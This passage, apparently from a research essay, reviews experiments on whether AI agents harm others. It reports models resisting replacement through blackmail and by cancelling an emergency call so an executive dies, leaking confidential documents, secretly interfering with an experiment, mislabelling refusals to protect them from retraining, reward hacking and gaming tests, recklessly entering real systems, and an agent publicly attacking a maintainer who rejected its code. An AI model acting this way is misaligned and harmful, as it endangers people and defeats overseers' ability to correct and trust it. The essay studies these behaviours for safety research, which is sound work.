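Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model was told it was playing a game. However, the reported percentages and spreads fit just six trials per setting, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence about a game and in one trial with it. If that sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time.

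A second experiment also casts doubt on a simple survival instinct, because neither of these two models consistently put its own survival first. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed only a third of the time, though it had shared its energy in 83.3% of the trials without food.

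Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival strategies from human writing. This is plausible, since nobody had trained them in this world and their parameters didn't change during the experiment. But five of the eight models never attacked in the test without food, though they were presumably trained on many similar stories. The later stages of training probably explain much of the difference.

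Newer models also differ widely. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested how often 15 models resisted being shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained when their user needed something else. The models resisted in 26.4% of episodes overall, but the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both come from Google, so exposure to human text probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Whether scarcity makes language models attack

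In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed each turn. The agents attacked each other 76 times in one game and 85 in another when they needed the least food, but only 19 times when they needed the most, mainly because most of them soon died. Attacks made up about 12% of actions in the easiest conditions and 9% in the hardest, so unlike in Gathering, scarcity didn't make the agents more aggressive.

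Pasichnyk also ran a game in which food was easy to get and agents competed to reproduce. There were no attacks. But this was a single run on a smaller grid, and the agents could send messages, so the change in what they competed for may not explain the lack of attacks.

*TerraLingua* (2026) found that conflict and killing were rare among language-model agents and that sharing was common. Aggression was highest when food was abundant. During training, a Gathering agent gained more reward by attacking when food was scarce. A language model instead responds to a description of its situation, and it may attack because that description resembles stories about conflict, even when it has plenty of food.

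*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents run simulated towns for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model and a fifth used a mixture. Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude town had no crime, while the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days. According to figures quoted by IFLScience, the Gemini town had 683 crimes and was still running at the end. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, so the crime rate alone doesn't explain why the Grok town died out.

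The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed only two crimes, yet they all died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. This is hard to reconcile with a general survival instinct. Claude agents committed a few violent crimes in the mixed town but none in their own town, which suggests that the other agents influenced them. There was only one town of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

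Agents can also put others first. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent writes uses some of the energy that keeps it running. When the rules favoured cooperation, agents donated energy to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result.

### When training could favour spite

An agent in the Gathering game attacks because doing so gets it more apples. Spite, in the usual sense, means accepting a loss to harm someone else. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful only if it wants the harm for its own sake, which excludes an agent that accepts a loss now to deter future attacks.

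Developers could make harmful behaviour advantageous just by scoring agents against each other. In the last row of the apple table, an attacker loses one apple and its rival loses five. An agent that earns points only for its own apples should leave the rival alone. But if the developer keeps whichever agent has more apples, the attack helps the attacker, because it gains four apples relative to the rival.

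The effect depends on the size of the group. Suppose a developer compares each of N agents with the average of the others, and an agent gives up c apples to make one rival lose D. Its relative score changes by

D/(N − 1) − c

Suppose an attack lowers one rival's payoff by D = 5 and the attacker's own by c = 1. The attacker's payoff relative to the average of its rivals then changes by +4 in a group of two agents, +1.5 in a group of three and −0.95 in a group of 101. Harming one rival puts the attacker ahead only in groups of fewer than six, because in larger groups it lowers the rivals' average by too little to offset the attacker's own loss. An attack that hurt all the rivals at once would put the attacker ahead in a group of any size.

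Relative scoring rewards agents for harming their rivals, but an agent could do so only in order to win. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose lead to the same moves. Training on such games alone can't separate these motives, and Macé and colleagues warn that including many such games in training could favour a general wish to harm others.

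Spite can also benefit agents that aren't scored relative to each other, by making their threats credible in games like Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. But in theoretical models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection doesn't favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them.

If the threat of endless punishment keeps every agent cooperative during training, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training cannot correct its harshness. Macé and colleagues also suggest that competition between groups could favour spite towards outsiders, which is the closest parallel to chimpanzee communities.

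Their remedies include scoring agents on absolute performance, rewarding them for helping others and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They accept that agents may sometimes need to punish bad behaviour. They also recognise that a less spiteful AI might get worse deals from others, though they expect this effect to be small.

### What the agents learned

The Gathering agents' motive to attack is best described as conditional. Leibo and colleagues compare Q-learning to the way animals form habits, and say it covers only the part of cooperation that doesn't involve conscious deliberation. If someone made apples plentiful after training, an agent would probably keep shooting at rivals until further training lowered its estimate of a shot's value. An agent that attacked only to get more apples would stop once it understood that shooting no longer helped. The evolved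 agents also fit the conditional reading, though the PolyWorld cannibals may have killed each other only because they lived so close together.

The language models' attacks look more like killing as a means to another goal. In one trial an agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), researchers told an agent to care about its own survival and reproduction. Nothing in the prompt told it to attack others of its own type, but it decided to kill one and gave competition to reproduce as its reason. However, the reasons a model writes may not be what caused its action, and a model playing a desperate survivor would give similar ones.

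None of these experiments shows that an agent wanted others dead for its own sake. The Gathering agents could not have learned such a goal from real deaths, because their victims always came back. A better test would let a trained agent give up apples to shoot a rival that can't pick any. An agent trained only on its own total should learn to refuse. If an agent trained on relative scores kept giving up apples to shoot after the developer stopped comparing scores, it would probably have learned either spite or a habit of attacking. Offering it a way to make the rival lose points without shooting could help show which.

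## What language models do when harm to people would serve a goal

The agents in Gathering learned to attack because attacks brought them more apples. Companies that train language models for office work don't normally reward harm to people, so any motive to harm would need another source. Researchers look for such motives by testing trained models in invented situations where harm would be useful. They also change one part of a model's training and check what else changes.

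### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of 16 language models from several companies. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

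In a more extreme scenario, the model can let Kyle die. A fault locks him in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces Anthropic's results for ten models, each tested 100 times. Five of them also appear in his chart of blackmail rates.

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the emergency call |
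|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |

Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the call in 93% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22% and GPT-4.5 in 7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did, though a model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of never cancelling it in 100 runs. DeepSeek-R1 let Kyle die more often than it blackmailed him. The two scenarios differ in too many details to show that it prefers killing, but the rates clearly don't rank the models by how serious a harm they would cause.

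In their written reasoning, the models describe Kyle's death as a means to an end. In one of its rare lethal runs, GPT-4.5 wrote that cancelling the call was a "clear strategic necessity" because nobody else at the company would carry out the replacement. Anthropic also ran a control version in which the model had no reason to want Kyle dead, and each of the ten models cancelled the call in at most 1% of those runs. That figure is low partly because Anthropic excluded any model above 1%. Such a model might have cancelled the call out of carelessness or for a reason nobody had given it.

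The control has another weakness. Removing the planned replacement meant that Kyle's death no longer helped the model, but also that Kyle had done nothing to provoke it. A model with a motive to hurt anyone who threatened it would therefore have behaved just as well in the control. A better test would keep the threat but make the death useless to the model, for instance by having a colleague carry out the replacement on schedule whatever happened to Kyle. A model that kills only as a means should then not stop the ambulance.

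Anthropic's corporate espionage scenario comes closer to ruling out revenge, though the harm was much smaller. In it, a fictional company adopted plans that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential documents. The researchers made clear that the model was not facing replacement and would gain nothing by leaking. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs. The rate was only 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models. Salib reports that in the control runs, which had no conflict or threat, no model attempted blackmail and the only leak was in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

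A newly given goal can be enough to make a model act against its employer. This fits the view that models harm people as a means to a goal, and it doesn't require anything like the chimpanzees' urge to attack. The evidence about self-preservation is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle even after the researchers assured it that its replacement would share its goals. It wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't verify this and that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its task. It may have valued survival only for the sake of the task, or it may have been rationalizing something it would have done anyway.

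### How much the scenarios can tell us

Anthropic described the server-room scenario as "highly unrealistic". The researchers deliberately closed off the ethical options, for example by including emails in which colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and they say models preferred ethical methods when these were available. The prompts also put the important facts close together. A model may have used the affair because an affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot, which Anthropic called a "Chekhov's gun" effect. When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

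Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. That purpose doesn't make the results wrong, but scenarios chosen for their effect are not a sample of ordinary office work, so the 94% figure is not a forecast.

Salib accepts that the tests left the models few options, but he still finds the results worrying because real situations can leave few options too. Companies replace their models regularly, and a model may not expect to talk them out of it. Salib also argues that the results could understate the danger if the models suspected a test. When Anthropic asked models to consider whether they were being tested, the models blackmailed, leaked and killed less often in the runs where they suspected a test. But runs in which a model decides the threat is real may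 differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much the belief itself mattered.

Boudry's explanation of apparent malice, that a model is continuing a story about a rogue AI, may also apply here. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Claude in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not named Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour more firmly to the Claude character than to AI systems in general.

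Models tend to behave better when they treat a scenario as a test, but may behave worse when they treat it as a thriller they are writing. A critic who objects that the models recognized the situation as unreal therefore also needs to say whether they treated it as a test or as a story.

### Newer models

Newer Claude models do much better on the original test. According to an Anthropic summary quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but add that this covers only their current tests and doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Their main measure averages three scenarios, which involve blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A model that has stopped doing those things would probably let the ambulance reach Kyle, but these figures don't measure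 that.

Test awareness could also explain part of the improvement. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites findings by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that newer open models more often mention that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are. The rate of such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of the open model OLMo 3 that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

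Some of the researchers behind the 2025 study later looked for new failures by testing models from six developers in simulated jobs (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). None of their four case studies involves a death. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it thought would stop a model from withdrawing its consent. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. This behaviour looks more like concern for another AI system than hostility to people.

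Another of their experiments included a comparison that the server-room scenario lacked. Claude models read transcripts in which another model had refused an order, for example to help with mass surveillance, and had to label the refusal "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered "compliant" in 67 of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would have that effect, it gave the wrong answer in only three of 90.

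The two versions used the same transcripts and correct answers and differed only in the consequence. The model therefore gave false labels mostly to protect behaviour it approved of. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for failures in particular models and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models care about, so these rates can't be used to rank developers.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. They describe this as an attempt to coerce him into accepting the code. It could also have been retaliation for the rejection, and the attack alone isn't enough to tell which it was. It would have been more informative to see how the agent behaved if the volunteer had given in or someone else had accepted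 the code.

### Hostility learned from insecure code

Language models can also become hostile when nobody has given them a goal that hostility would serve. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Some of the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects or said that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

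A common explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. Engels and Nanda (2026) describe one version, the persona selection model, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training favours the kind of assistant that would produce the new examples. Someone who secretly gives users flawed code is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas someone who supplies the same code for a class is not.

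Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a malicious character is at first only a thousandth as likely as a helpful one, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely to hide a flaw in a piece of code. Two such examples make the malicious character 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one:

(1/1,000) × 50 × 50 = 2.5

If both characters are equally likely to supply flawed code for a class, such examples leave the odds at 1 to 1,000. Gradient training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows why the same code could have such different effects.

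Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the idea that narrow training draws on what is already in the model. Before any narrow training, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question. This activity helped predict how misaligned the model's answer to the same question would be after training. They also tried several training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, the misalignment was uneven across questions. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the persona account, because a model that had adopted one consistently malicious character should be malicious almost everywhere.

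In evolutionary terms, the hostility is a by-product of learning to write insecure code. The link between the two probably comes from human writing, not from any benefit hostility brought in training.

Of the behaviour described here, these hostile statements come closest to showing a wish for people to die as an end in itself, since the models gained nothing by making them. But saying that humans deserve to suffer is much easier than acting on it. None of these studies tested whether a model would give up part of its score, or abandon its task, to cause a death that was of no use to it, so they provide no evidence that any model had such a wish.

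### Cheating that spreads

Training on insecure code was artificial, but something similar can happen when a model learns to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in its own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

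In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result outside a commercial training run. They used the prompt to tell some models about possible hacks and taught others about them through invented documents. The worst examples of misalignment came from models that learned of the hacks from the prompt, but some of the models trained on documents misbehaved more often. The researchers also saw more misalignment in a setting where the model reasoned about the hack before using it.

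According to the persona account, this may happen because a model that repeatedly cheats comes to resemble a character who cheats in general. A remedy called inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea. During training, the developer tells the model that the hack is acceptable, so that using it no longer goes against instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this can reduce undesirable generalisation but doesn't always prevent it.

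This finding is more relevant to the argument from evolution than the blackmail is. The coding environments were part of ordinary training, and they rewarded something the developer had not intended, as we would expect from Premise 3. But they rewarded cheating on tests, and this led to broader misbehaviour, not an urge to kill.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model may cheat without ever thinking about its score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learned to drive a boat in circles in a video game because this earned points, although it had no concept of a score. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, does what it expects its grader to reward, and may avoid cheating because it thinks the grader would notice. An honest model and a reward-seeking one can therefore behave identically in training.

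Højmark and colleagues separated the influence of a grader's preferences from that of company leaders' preferences by changing what models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demanded honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

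| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For their main results, which concern harmless choices of coding style, the team measured this kind of difference with a log-odds gap:

Δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Here a is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it, and b is the rate when another authority favours it and the grader doesn't. For the promises, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The grader's apparent preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one.

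The team also tested the measure on models whose preferences it had set. The measure usually identified whether a model aimed to please the grader or company leaders, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users. Over the course of o3's training, beliefs about the grader increasingly influenced its coding style, while the effect of conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Deliberately training open models to reward hack had a similar effect. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

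All the versions of o3 came from a training run meant to increase ability, with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. vigji also didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, which is a further reason for caution. vigji, who did the work during a training course, chose Olmo 3 because its developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The model may have had too little of the right kind of training to become a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may have changed its beliefs less effectively. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce strong reward-seeking in every model.

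The late version of o3 had a motive that depended on its beliefs, roughly as a raider's urge to attack depends on outnumbering the victim. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid modification and gain influence later. The difference matters most once the grader is gone, because a model that sought approval only to protect another goal would then be free to pursue that goal.

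Meinke says that reward-seekers behave well under oversight and would misbehave as soon as they expected graders to be absent or easy to fool. That seems too strong for a model that seeks approval for its own sake. Without a grader, it has no particular reason to be kind or to hurt anyone. A flawed grader is more dangerous, because a reward-seeker that expected the grader to reward a harmful act would have a reason to carry it out. None of the experiments used a grader that rewarded injuring someone.

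### Harm through recklessness

A model can also harm people when the harm is neither its goal nor necessary to achieve it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

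Meinke attributes another incident, in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, to reward-seeking. He argues that nobody had rewarded the models for such a break-in during training, but that they reasoned their way to it in pursuit of a high score. If he is right, a motive learned in training led to new behaviour.

Recklessness doesn't fit any of the three readings of "lethal drive". A driver who speeds through a town to make a delivery doesn't want to hit anyone, and hitting someone wouldn't help with the delivery. An AI system controlling dangerous equipment could kill in the same way, and tests for hostility or for a willingness to kill for a goal might not reveal the danger.

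### Training against harmful behaviour

Developers can also use training to reduce harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's training had not accidentally rewarded blackmail. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of agents using tools, so Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining when situations were unfamiliar.

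Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced temptations like those in the tests and resisted them. Misbehaviour across the three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%. Both sets showed an AI behaving well, so the added reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the two results.

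The team got better results still from a less direct method, training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This reduced its misbehaviour to roughly 1%, about the same as the best set of temptation examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

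In another experiment, the team used invented documents about those principles, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that fiction and other text can influence how a model behaves as an agent. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking in an environment that encourages it.

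*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to directly reward good character traits, such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and that this improved behaviour on several other tests. OpenAI hasn't released its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own. They reproduced the main results in the open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps, or about 51,000 attempts in all. The trained model also better resisted prompts that tried to give it a harmful persona. Results were much weaker with other models, perhaps because the data wasn't good enough or because the newer models had less room to improve.

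Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem with their most obvious method. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. The blackmail score alone would not have revealed that, in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

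Removing bad examples is no more dependable. Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that was trained on another model's answers and that used blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. They traced the blackmail largely to this teacher model. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with a different model's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts and answers did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining answers carried it. A willingness to blackmail can therefore pass from one model to another even after a developer removes the examples that look responsible.
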